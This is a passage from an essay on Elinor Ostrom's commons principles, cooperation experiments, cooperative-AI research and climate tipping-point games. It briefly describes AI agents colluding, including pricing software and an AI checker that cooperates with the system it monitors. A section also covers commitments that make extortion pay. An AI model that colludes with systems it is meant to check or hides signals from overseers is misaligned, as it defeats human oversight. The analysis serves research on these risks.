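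If p is the chance that the agency judges a herder correctly, restraint pays when

10 − 2(1 − p) > 11 − 2p

or when p is above 0.75. AI could help a great deal here, for example by spotting fishing boats in satellite images. An agency that improved from 70% to 80% would go from doing harm to solving the dilemma. But the sum takes for granted that the agency knows how many cattle the pasture can feed, costs nothing to run and employs honest officials. Ostrom describes poor countries that nationalised village forests and then hired too few foresters, on such low pay that they commonly took bribes.

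She suggested that the herders instead write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. They know the pasture, they see each other every day, and either can refuse a contract that would leave them worse off. She didn't think this would always work, and her book describes failures as well as successes.

### A water court in Valencia

On the irrigated plain around Valencia, Spain, more than 80% of the farms are smaller than a hectare, and they depend on a river whose flow varies widely. When water is low, the farms along a canal take turns, usually starting at the top. Each farmer opens the gate and takes as much water as the crops need, with no time limit, as long as none is wasted. A farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives must wait for the next round.

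The next farmer in line for water usually stands nearby and watches. Hired guards called ditch-riders patrol the canal, and the farmers watch them too. Every two or three years the farmers elect an official called the syndic, who oversees the guards and must farm land on the same canal. For centuries the syndics of seven canals have met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral to hear disputes, without lawyers and in front of many onlookers. The syndic whose canal is involved steps aside, and the others decide the case on the spot.

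Two books of fines survive from Castellón, where irrigators had a very similar system. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in total. About 200 thefts were recorded, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts for each one they caught, farmers would have taken only about 3% of their chances to steal.

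The fines were tiny, often just a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones. Officials seem to have adjusted them to the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the farmer could afford. Ostrom thinks this kept the farmers on the guards' side. Someone who stole water once to save a dying crop paid a small fine and felt some embarrassment, then went back to following the rules.

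There were few thefts left to prevent, so a sensor on every gate could have caught only a few more thieves. The farmers would still have needed someone whose judgment they would accept about whether a desperate neighbour deserved a heavy fine.

### Eight design principles

The detailed rules of long-lived institutions differ widely, even between neighbouring parts of Spain, so Ostrom looked for conditions they shared and found eight. The table lists them in simplified form, with an estimate of what AI could contribute to each. The second and third columns are not Ostrom's, since she died in 2012, before today's kind of AI agents existed.

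| Ostrom's principle | What AI could make cheaper | What would still depend on people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Mapping the resource, keeping a register | Deciding whom to exclude |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | Forecasting yields, calculating shares | Agreeing on what is fair |
| 3. Most people affected can help change the rules | Collecting views, drafting options | Having a real say |
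| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | Watching, measuring, keeping records | Control over the monitor |
| 5. Penalties that start small and increase | Tracking past offences | The right to punish, and knowing when not to |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Gathering evidence, suggesting settlements | Accepting the decision |
| 7. Governments that let users make their own rules | Very little | Nearly everything |
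| 8. Several layers of organisation for larger systems | Passing information between layers | Dividing power among them |

The savings would probably be largest for monitoring and record keeping, and substantial for small disputes, where the cost of establishing the facts can exceed the amount at stake. The third and seventh principles depend mostly on legitimacy and local authority. When Nepal's government nationalised forests that villages had managed, villagers who felt they had lost control began to overuse them. In 1978 the government began returning forests, with encouraging results. Better forecasts of tree growth would not have made up for the villagers' loss of control.

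AI might be able to take over at least the design of rules. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishers had been fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. After more than a decade of trial and error, they settled on a lottery with daily rotation. An AI system with good catch data might have found such a scheme in an afternoon. Every September each eligible fisher draws a named site, then moves one site east each day until January, and one site west each day after that. Whoever has a good site that day will be there early to use it and will notice an intruder.

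But the scheme had no binding legal force, according to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025), a case file that university researchers maintain. It worked because the fishers agreed to it again each year and defended their own turns. That may not be enough where some sites yield far more than others, since Kaivanto (2018) finds that a lottery then needs additional arrangements to enforce itself. Ostrom rated Alanya's institution "fragile", partly because it set no limit on how many people could fish, and the case file reports finding no later evidence of how it fared.

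A federation of nine irrigation groups in the Philippines shows more clearly what an outside designer can miss. Its members contributed about 16,000 days of unpaid work in 1980, some of it dangerous, and attendance was about 94%. The researcher Robert Siy showed that a different division of the water would increase harvests downstream without reducing them upstream. But the groups shared water roughly in proportion to the labour and materials they supplied, so a group that received more water might also have had to supply more workers, which perhaps it didn't have. When Siy asked the irrigators about their main problems, none complained about how they shared the water. Ostrom adds that when outside experts design irrigation systems for efficiency without involving the farmers, they often get neither efficiency nor the farmers' cooperation.

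Penalties raise a similar difficulty. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules of the commons, for example by cutting trees that were too large. The inspectors kept quiet because they knew their neighbours were desperate and expected the trouble to pass. The villagers tried to limit what they took, and the commons survived. The inspectors would have found it harder to keep quiet if an automatic system had logged every tree.

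### Testing the principles

Ostrom drew up her list partly by studying institutions she had chosen because they had lasted. She also looked at failed institutions, and none met more than three of the principles, which was encouraging, but she had few cases. Twenty years later, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) rated how far each of 91 studies supported the principles, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.73. It also coded 77 individual cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully.

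The results for monitoring are the most relevant to AI. Communities with monitors succeeded in 32 of 42 cases, and those without them in 3 of 21. When the monitors were users or answered to users, 27 of 28 communities succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 when the monitors were neither users nor accountable to them. Accountable monitoring had stronger support than any other principle in the review.

Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal. In one, the households that used the forest paid two guards and supervised them. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, and by the end of the study people were cutting too much timber. Who controls the monitoring might also matter when it is done with cameras and AI models. A village that can inspect its monitoring system, correct it and replace the supplier may manage better than one that a distant ministry watches with the same equipment.

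These counts are suggestive, but they do not prove that the principles cause success. Most studies did not report on every principle, so each comparison uses a different and sometimes very small set of cases. Cause and effect can also run the other way. A study of 95 Indian forests found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers hired them in response. All three reviewers worked at Ostrom's university, and she commented on their draft, although they tried to limit bias by following each study's own judgments.

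They report three main criticisms of the principles:

- The list is incomplete. It leaves out trust and the characteristics of the resource, as well as outside forces such as markets, which can make people less dependent on a shared forest and so less careful with it.
- It may not apply to anything much larger than the communities it came from.
- It treats communities as more united and rational than they are, and officials may use it as a blueprint without regard to local history.

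Cox and colleagues largely accept the first criticism and say they have no data to settle the second. They reject the idea that the principles have to be a blueprint, and conclude that meeting them makes success more likely but not certain. An AI adviser that gave every village the same eight-point plan would be an example of what the critics fear.

### Talk and sanctions in the laboratory

Real communities differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a single rule. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) therefore built a small commons in the laboratory. Eight people each receive 25 tokens per round. They can put tokens into a safe investment or into a shared pool, which pays well at first but less as it fills up, rather like a fishery. If X is the number of tokens in the pool, the group's gain over the safe investment is

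18X − X²/4

The group's gain is highest, at 324, when players put in a total of 36 tokens. Players share the gain in proportion to their tokens, so each is tempted to add more. In the Nash equilibrium, each puts in 8, for a total of 64, and the gain falls to 128.

A technology that makes everyone more productive can also make cheating more tempting. Suppose the players agree to put in 4.5 tokens each on average, which would earn them about 41 apiece. A player who secretly puts in 20 earns about 102, while the others drop to about 23. In another version of the game, each player has only 10 tokens, and a cheat can earn at most about 76. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, compares the 10-token version to farmers who cut trees with handsaws, and the other version to farmers with chainsaws.

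She gives these results for the 25-token version, as a percentage of the highest possible gain:

| Condition | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no sanctions | 21% | – |
| One chance to talk | 55% | – |
| Repeated chances to talk | 73% | – |
| Sanctions without talk | 37% | 9% |
| One chance to talk, plus sanctions the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, plus sanctions the players voted for | 93% | 90% |

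Talk helped a lot even though nobody enforced the players' promises. In the 10-token version, repeated talk raised the yield from 34% to 99%. To test whether talk worked just by helping players find the best strategy, another experimenter, Robert Moir, told players the best joint strategy outright. Their behaviour changed for one round and then reverted. The players who talked had also made promises to each other and could scold the group when someone broke them.

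Sanctions without talk left the groups worse off than no sanctions. Players paid a fee to fine others and did so too often, sometimes apparently to retaliate against whoever they suspected of having fined them. They fined more when the fee was lower. If AI makes it easier to punish, people may well punish more, and in this experiment that would not have helped a group that had made no agreement.

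Groups that had voted for their own sanctions got the best results. This fits Ostrom's third principle, but these groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the vote may not fully explain their results.

### Conditional cooperation

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr tested this in 2001 with 44 students in the four-player public goods game. Each student stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. About half would give more as the others gave more, though often slightly less than the others' average. About 30% would give nothing, no matter what the others gave.

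A mixture like this can explain why contributions fall over time. In a group of four, for example, three players might start by giving 20 tokens and then match the group's average from the previous round, while the fourth never gives anything. The average in the first round is 15, so the three give 15 in the second, which brings the average down to 11.25. By the sixth round they are giving fewer than 5 tokens each, although they would have kept giving all 20 if the fourth player had done the same.

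Ostrom found the same attitude among irrigators and herders, who in effect promise to follow the rules, except in emergencies, as long as most others do. Monitoring therefore deters cheats and also reassures honest people. A farmer who watches the canal and sees no theft learns that it is safe to keep following the rules. AI could provide this reassurance cheaply to groups too large for members to watch each other, if most members are complying. If they aren't, an accurate report might make the remaining cooperators give up sooner.

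### Who pays for punishment

Punishing a free rider is itself a public good. In the game with 20 tokens, a free rider gains 12 by giving nothing. If any player can spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else, cancelling that gain costs 4 tokens. If the free rider responds by giving all 20 tokens in the next round, every player's return from the pool rises by 8. The punisher then gains 4 tokens overall and the other two cooperators gain 8 each, so each cooperator would rather someone else did the punishing.

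Fehr and Gächter removed even that benefit in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). They had 240 students play this game for six rounds with punishment and six without, and reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the same person twice. If punishment made a free rider contribute more, only strangers would benefit. More than 80% of the students still paid to punish someone at least once. In the last round without punishment, 59% contributed nothing, whereas in the last round with it, 78% contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens.

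Some people will punish free riders at their own expense, apparently because free riding makes them angry. Institutions can rely less on this willingness by rewarding enforcement. In Castellón, for example, the accuser received a third of the fine and the syndic the rest. Automatic enforcement could go further by charging offenders without anyone having to confront a neighbour, though someone would still have to decide what counts as an offence.

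People sometimes punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Players in Athens, Muscat and several other cities often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they did. Some of this was probably revenge by free riders for earlier penalties. Punishing cooperators was more common in societies with weaker norms against things like tax evasion and less trust in the law.

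Students in one city can't represent a whole country, but the pattern is a serious warning to anyone who hopes to spread cooperation by providing better tools for punishment. The tools were identical in Boston and Athens. An AI service that made it nearly free to report or penalise others could support cooperation in one place and help free riders take revenge on cooperators in another.

### From villages to the planet

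The main objection to Ostrom's view is that we can learn little about global problems from villages. Ostrom herself limited her evidence to groups of between 50 and 15,000 people, each within a single country, who depended heavily on a renewable resource and could not do major harm to outsiders. Climate change involves billions of people in nearly 200 countries, and many of those who suffer most from emissions have no say in them. A finance minister who could be out of office in two years may also have less reason to cooperate than the farmers of Valencia, who could expect their grandchildren to share the canal with their neighbours' grandchildren.

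Ostrom agreed that Hardin's model fits some large resources. She pointed to the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries, where users had little ability to communicate, build trust or change the rules. But in *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999) argued for reassessing how generally his theory applies, since people have organised themselves to manage shared resources for thousands of years.

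Ostrom's eighth principle was her answer to the problem of size. Valencia's farmers governed their 16,000 hectares at several levels. Each canal had its own officials, the syndics dealt with matters that affected several canals, and regional and national governments stood above them. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1998) argued that completely independent local systems have limits, and that societies should encourage "polycentric" governance, in which many authorities of different sizes overlap. A village that manages its stream well may still need a larger body to deal with pollution from upstream.

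In later papers she applied this idea to climate change. She argued that cities, regions and firms need not wait for a global treaty, because cutting emissions often brings them cleaner air or lower fuel bills, and they can learn from each other's attempts. AI could make these separate efforts easier to manage by comparing results from thousands of places and translating between different systems of records. But local benefits are enough to motivate only some of the necessary cuts. Ostrom acknowledged that some places would still free ride, and that a strict rule in one place can cause a polluting factory to move to another.

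The evidence for nesting is also the weakest in the review by Cox and colleagues. Communities with nesting succeeded in 27 of 40 cases, and those without it in 4 of 11. Most of these communities at least had a national government above them, while the mackerel states have no government above them.

The nearest thing they have is the regional fisheries commission, whose other members now penalise Russian boats that exceed the commission's cap. As in Castellón, fellow users impose the penalty, but the irrigators there accepted the rules under which they were fined, whereas Russia had set itself a quota 45 times as large as the cap. AI can help count the fish that Russian boats land, but a more accurate count doesn't give Russia a reason to accept the cap.

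## The case that AI must be designed to cooperate

The farmers of Valencia could run a water court because they already knew how to judge their neighbours' intentions, argue, keep promises and make rules. Researchers in a field called cooperative AI think AI agents will need the same skills, and that someone will have to develop those skills deliberately because agents won't gain them just by becoming more capable.

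Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues set out the field's agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They complained that AI research had concentrated on making individual agents clever, often by having them play games such as chess, go and two-player poker. In these games one side's gain is the other's loss, so an agent can't learn to cooperate by playing them. By their rough count, 10–15% of the multi-agent research cited in machine-learning papers was about pure conflict, compared with 2% of that cited in economics papers. Pure conflict is unusual. If two players have two options each, there are 144 distinct games, depending on how the players rank the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority they have some interest in common.

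*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* led to a $15 million foundation for this kind of research, according to GovAI's page on the paper. In *Cooperative AI* (2021), a comment in *Nature*, Hadfield, Dafoe and four others urged scientists to rethink AI as "deeply social". They observed, in a passage excerpted by The Living Library, that self-driving cars were mastering their physical surroundings but still had little skill at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians.

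Some of this is out of date, because today's AI agents learn largely from human writing, which is full of people cooperating, and can explain themselves to a stranger in plain language. The case now rests more on incentives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which Krier and 43 others wrote, expects agents with the same goal to work together better as they become more capable, but is much less confident about agents whose goals differ. A buyer and a seller can lose a good deal because each holds out for a better price without knowing how far the other would go. Such failures come from what each side stands to gain, so "general advances in AI may not solve such problems by default".

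### Loyal agents and bad outcomes

Much safety research is about alignment, which means making an AI agent do what its user intends. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a vertical problem, between a person and a machine, and cooperation as a horizontal one, between people who want different things. For example, an agent perfectly aligned with Iceland would still argue for Iceland to get a larger share of the mackerel catch.

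*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows that even a small difference in goals can be disastrous. In its example, two AI agents each provide half of a service, which is only as good as its worse half. Each agent picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its half. Its score is the quality of the whole service, plus 4 if it picked the lower quality or 2 if both picked the same.

If both agents pick 7, each scores 9. If one drops to 6, it scores 10 and the other's score falls to 6. If both pick 6, each scores 8, and dropping to 5 earns 9. An agent can gain by dropping one level in this way until both are at 0. There each scores 2, and an agent that raised its quality would score nothing, so both picking 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium. If the qualities ran from 0 to 700 and the bonus stayed at 4, the agents would care almost entirely about the service, but the equilibrium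 would still be 0.

According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own score would end up there. An agent better at finding its own best move would probably just get there sooner.

### Four abilities

Dafoe and colleagues name four abilities that cooperation requires: understanding, communication, commitment and institution-building. Each can help in the public goods game with 20 tokens, though not equally.

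Understanding means predicting what others will do, and knowing what they want and believe. An agent that could tell conditional cooperators from free riders could choose to play only with the cooperators, and such a group might keep giving all 20 tokens. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that understanding can also do harm. If two players know they will face the same dilemma exactly ten times, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in the tenth round, because nothing comes after it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Players who can't reason that far ahead may cooperate for most of the game and end up richer.

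Communication can be enough to get people to cooperate in a stag hunt, but in a dilemma it mostly helps them work out what they are promising. In Ostrom's laboratory commons, the best total averaged 4.5 tokens per player, so the players had to agree on who would put in 4 and who 5 before anyone could say what counted as cheating. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Talk is less useful there, because a driver who hears "I'm going straight" can pretend not to have heard.

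The most useful kind of commitment is conditional. Three of the four players might bind themselves to give 20 tokens each if all four do, and nothing otherwise. The fourth then gets 32 tokens by joining and 20 by refusing, so even a selfish player joins. Some American states have made a similar promise for presidential elections, to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same.

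Institutions change the game itself. A fine of more than 12 tokens for giving nothing would make it cheaper to contribute everything than to contribute nothing. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people could decide what an institution should achieve and let an AI system design it. But they worry that people might not trust rules they can't understand. Part of the appeal of an ordinary election is that anyone can understand how the votes are counted, and a more sophisticated voting system could lose that appeal.

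The first two abilities have improved a great deal as language models have become more capable, but the other two depend on more than an agent's skill. Even a clever agent's promise is worth little if nobody can check it or penalise the agent for breaking it.

### Programs that read each other's code

A person can make a promise but can't open up their mind for inspection. A computer program can at least show its code. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate what this might make possible with two charitable funds, each with its last $10,000 to give away. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, whoever pays for it. Each values clean streets in its own town at 3 units per dollar and gets nothing from clean streets in the other's. In thousands of units, Fund 1's result comes first:

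| | Fund 2 gives to the climate | Fund 2 cleans its own streets |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 gives to the climate | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| Fund 1 cleans its own streets | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Each fund does better by cleaning its own streets, whatever the other does, so they end up with 30 each when they could have had 40. Suppose each fund hands its decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. The simplest solution is a program that gives to the climate if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise cleans the streets. If both funds submit it, both give to the climate, and neither can gain by switching programs. But a single extra space in one program would end the cooperation, and two funds in different towns would probably have different code.

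A more flexible program could run the other program to see what it does, then copy it. If both programs try this, though, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way out:

1. With a 1% chance, give to the climate without checking.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this one as its opponent, and do whatever it does.

When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but each has a 1% chance of stopping the chain by giving to the climate. The chain stops after about 100 simulations on average. The answer then passes back up the chain, and both funds give to the climate. If one fund switches to a program that always cleans the streets, the other program copies it 99% of the time. The fund that switched gets 50 1% of the time and 30 otherwise, for an average of 30.2, much less than the 40 it gets when both give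 to the climate.

The 1% chance means this program sometimes gives to a cheat. A stricter program, which Conitzer and Oesterheld trace to work by Barasz and colleagues and by Andrew Critch, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will too. Two such programs can cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if you can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", you can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. So the statement is provable, and both programs cooperate if they have enough time to find the proof.

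Being able to run a copy of another agent could also help when one side has to go first. Suppose one agent can give $10 to a second, who receives $30 and may send $15 back. A selfish second agent would keep the money, so the first wouldn't give any. But if the first can check what the second will do by running a copy of it beforehand, the second can't tell whether it is the copy or the real one. If the first gives whenever it doesn't check, a second agent that always keeps the money gets $30 when the first hasn't checked and nothing when it has. The second therefore does better by returning $15 as long as the first checks more than half the time.

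These results are promising, but they are mostly theory. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the idea of agents reading each other's code had yet to be used in practice. The code of a modern AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal much about what the model will do. You learn more by running the model, but you still need to know that the other side will use the same model in the actual interaction. Conitzer and Oesterheld report experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection even when the programs could read each other and a cooperative solution existed. These experiments are some of the better evidence that designers have to aim for cooperation.

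### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the ways groups of AI agents can fail into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | What happens | Main remedies | Likely effect of more capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together | Communication and shared conventions | Less of it |
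| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for them | Incentives, believable commitments and rules for agents | Possibly more |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate at the expense of others | Detection, and making secret cooperation harder | Possibly more |

Researchers tested whether two AI models acting as drivers could coordinate to let an ambulance through. They trained one to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, following Indian conventions. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. These were older models, and an announcement like Sweden's in 1967, when the country switched to driving on the right, would have solved the problem. But drivers can't always discuss which way to move when an ambulance is behind them.

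"Conflict" here covers overfishing as well as war. A minor case of it would arise if AI assistants booked a table at every restaurant in town so that their users could decide later. If everyone's assistant did this, the restaurants would look full and then sit half empty. The assistants could discuss the problem, but each user would still want to keep their options open, so a deposit for each booking would work better than discussion.

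Collusion needs almost the opposite treatment. Pricing software at German petrol stations seems to have learned to keep prices high, and helping it communicate or make binding promises would make things worse. Researchers have instead tried changing how such programs learn, restricting sellers to fewer possible prices, and rewording the messages between AI models to destroy any hidden signals. Collusion also matters for AI safety, because several safety plans rely on one AI system to check another's work, and a checker that cooperates too well with the system it checks would be worse than no checker at all.

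### Threats and cartels

Dafoe and colleagues admit that the abilities they want to build have harmful uses. An agent that understands what you want also knows where you are weak, and one that has learned to recognise honesty may be better at faking it. The ability to make binding commitments is especially problematic. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware victims have more reason to pay a gang that can guarantee to restore their locked files. A reliable promise can therefore make extortion more profitable. Commitments can also harm both sides, as when two drivers in a game of Chicken bind themselves to go straight and crash.

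Dafoe and colleagues still expect large increases in cooperative skill to do more good than harm if they are widely shared. They give three reasons. Cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, and harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train harder. And in evolution and history, larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than smaller, parasitic ones.

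I find none of these fully convincing.

When petrol stations collude, drivers lose everything the stations gain, plus the value of the trips they no longer make. Coercive skills cancel out only if both sides have them, and the side with the better agent may keep its advantage. Dafoe and colleagues themselves say that rivalry between groups probably drove much of the historical growth in cooperation, so people may have become better at cooperating within their groups partly to fight other groups.

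Their more practical suggestion is to favour abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. Ordinary talk may be one, since an agent can ignore messages that do it no good. Others are trusted mediators, hardware that proves what a sensor recorded, and contracts that take effect only when everyone involved agrees. Hammond and colleagues add permanent identities for AI agents, which would let them build reputations. An agent could also become known for carrying out its threats, but it would have to accept the losses from doing so and then escape punishment.

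Requiring consent would probably do the most to separate helpful commitments from harmful ones. Victims don't consent to blackmail, so tools for making contracts are safer than tools that let one agent bind itself alone. But consent doesn't prevent cartels, whose members all join willingly while their customers have no say. The program that helped the two charities would work just as well for two petrol companies if "give to the climate" became "keep the price high", because nothing in its code depends on what happens to outsiders.

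Penalties have the same weakness. In the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), the psychologists Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna note that the penalties that sustain cooperation can also enforce harmful customs. They plan to use explicit standards of fairness to judge the norms that AI agents settle on, so someone has to choose those standards.

Hammond and colleagues accept that it won't generally be possible to isolate the good uses entirely. They recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, such as those about nuclear weapons, although a commitment may be believable only if nobody can cancel it. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still list as an open question whether handing decisions to AI agents makes cooperation more or less likely.

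The abilities can therefore be only partly separated, and their effects depend heavily on who is left out of the deal. The countries that refuse to refuel Russian mackerel boats need to monitor catches, agree on a limit and stick together, whether they want to save the fish or take Russia's share.

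## Whether better information helps groups cooperate

Telling four people how the public goods game works doesn't change what any of them earns by keeping their tokens. But other facts can change what people expect to gain. A player who learns that one more contribution could save the whole group from disaster may have a selfish reason to make it. A country may also learn that the treaty it was about to sign is a bad deal for it. So better AI forecasts could turn a dilemma into a coordination game, leave it unchanged, or break up an agreement.

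### A disaster in a known place

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) built a game around a tipping point, a level of pollution beyond which part of the climate changes abruptly. Ten players each have €11 to spend on chips, which represent cuts in emissions. Each player can buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought pays €0.05 to each player, including the buyer. If the group buys fewer than 150 chips, each player loses €15.

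Without the €15 loss, this would be an ordinary social dilemma, because a cheap chip costs 10 cents and brings the group 50 cents, but the buyer gets only 5 cents. The loss changes the calculation, because each player ends with €12.50 if everyone buys 15 chips, but €4 in debt if nobody buys any. A separate €20 payment covers that debt.

If the other nine players have bought 15 chips each, the tenth would save €0.95 by skipping one expensive chip but lose €15. Even a selfish player buys the chip, so the game is like a stag hunt with ten hunters. It also has the stag hunt's bad equilibrium, in which nobody buys anything because no one can reach 150 chips alone.

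Now suppose the players know only that the threshold lies somewhere within a range, with every value equally likely. One more chip then reduces the chance of disaster instead of preventing it for certain. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. This is worth €1.50 to the buyer, more than the €0.95 the chip costs after the 5-cent return. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75 to the buyer, who does better not to buy it, even though it would be worth €7.50 to the group.

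In general, cooperation is an equilibrium only if

Qmax − Qmin ≤ X / (cB − b)

where Qmin and Qmax are the ends of the range, X is each player's loss in a disaster, cB is the price of an expensive chip and b is what each chip pays to each player. Here that is 15 / 0.95, or 15.8 chips. If the range is any wider, the game is a dilemma again, and buying nothing is its only equilibrium.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on 500 students in Magdeburg, with ten groups for each version of the game. The middle of the range was always 150. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

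| Threshold | Groups that avoided disaster | Average pledge | Average purchase | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of 30–80% | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% |
| 100–200 | None for certain, one with a chance of 7% | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% |

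Cooperation collapsed, as the theory predicted, when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20. No group bought more than 139 chips when the threshold was somewhere between 140 and 160.

Pledges rose slightly as the range widened, while purchases fell by half. In a questionnaire afterwards, players with a narrow range mostly said they had used their pledges to show what they intended to do, and those with a wide range mostly said they had used them to get other people to contribute.

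Each group played for money only once, and every player had the same costs and the same amount to lose, whereas countries differ widely in both. But the result is unusually clear for an experiment on cooperation, and it shows that knowing a fact about nature can partly replace enforcement. If governments know where a dangerous threshold lies, they have less need of penalties such as trade sanctions to keep each other from crossing it.

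### Warnings that arrive halfway

Climate negotiators have worked with a vague threshold for decades, so a precise forecast would reach them late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tried to reproduce this situation with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

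| What players knew | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 61% |

The vaguer warning didn't help. The more precise one clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but with ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance.

Even the groups with the precise warning ran a large risk. A group was completely safe if it paid $132, or $22 per player, but only two of the ten groups did. On average they paid about $124, almost exactly what the researchers' model predicts selfish players will pay. Another $1.30 from each player would have removed the remaining danger.

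The same researchers tested how groups respond to worse news in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), an experiment with 750 people. They played in groups of five, and each person had 40 tokens. Groups began knowing only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was close to 150. This was meant to resemble countries that aim to keep warming below 2°C and then learn that the danger begins nearer 1.5°C.

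| What players knew | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50–150 throughout | 80% | – |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 96% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |
| 100–200 throughout | Nearly all | 28% |
| Exactly 150 throughout | Nearly all | 64% |

(The paper prints 90% where the table has 96%. No number of groups out of 25 comes to 90%, and the accompanying significance test fits 24 of 25.)

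Almost all the warned groups passed the old target, but most missed the new one. Their success rates at 150 tokens were not significantly higher than those of groups that had faced a vague high threshold from the start. Limited time was part of the problem, because a group could contribute at most 100 tokens over the last five rounds. A group with 60 tokens at the halfway point therefore had to contribute 90% of the maximum to reach 150.

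The cost of reaching the target also played a part, since more than a third of the groups failed even when they knew from the start that they needed exactly 150 tokens. If a group reached 100 tokens with equal payments, each player kept 20, compared with 4 if nobody paid and disaster struck. At 150 tokens, each player kept only 10, and someone who paid a full share in a group that fell short ended up with 1. Cooperation was still worthwhile, but players had less to gain from trusting the others.

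### When learning breaks up a treaty

The players in these experiments all had the same stake in avoiding disaster, but countries have different stakes, and they may learn how different from a good forecast. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that countries are more likely to form a coalition before they learn this, and that better scientific information may therefore leave them worse off overall.

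This example uses invented numbers but follows the logic of their model. Three countries are considering a treaty to cut emissions. Each unit that any country cuts is worth 1 to country A, 2 to country B and 3 to country C. Cutting x units costs a country x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Countries that sign make the cuts that are best for the signatories as a group, while a country that stays out makes only the cuts that are best for itself.

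Suppose the countries have to decide whether to sign before they know which of them is A, B or C. Each expects a benefit of 2 from each unit cut. If all three sign, each cuts 6 units at a cost of 18. The total cut of 18 units is worth 36 to each country on average, so each expects to gain 18, and the three together gain 54. A country that stayed out would also expect to gain 18, but the model assumes that an indifferent country signs.

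If they learn which country is which before they sign, they face these payoffs:

| Country | All three sign | It alone stays out | No treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| C | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

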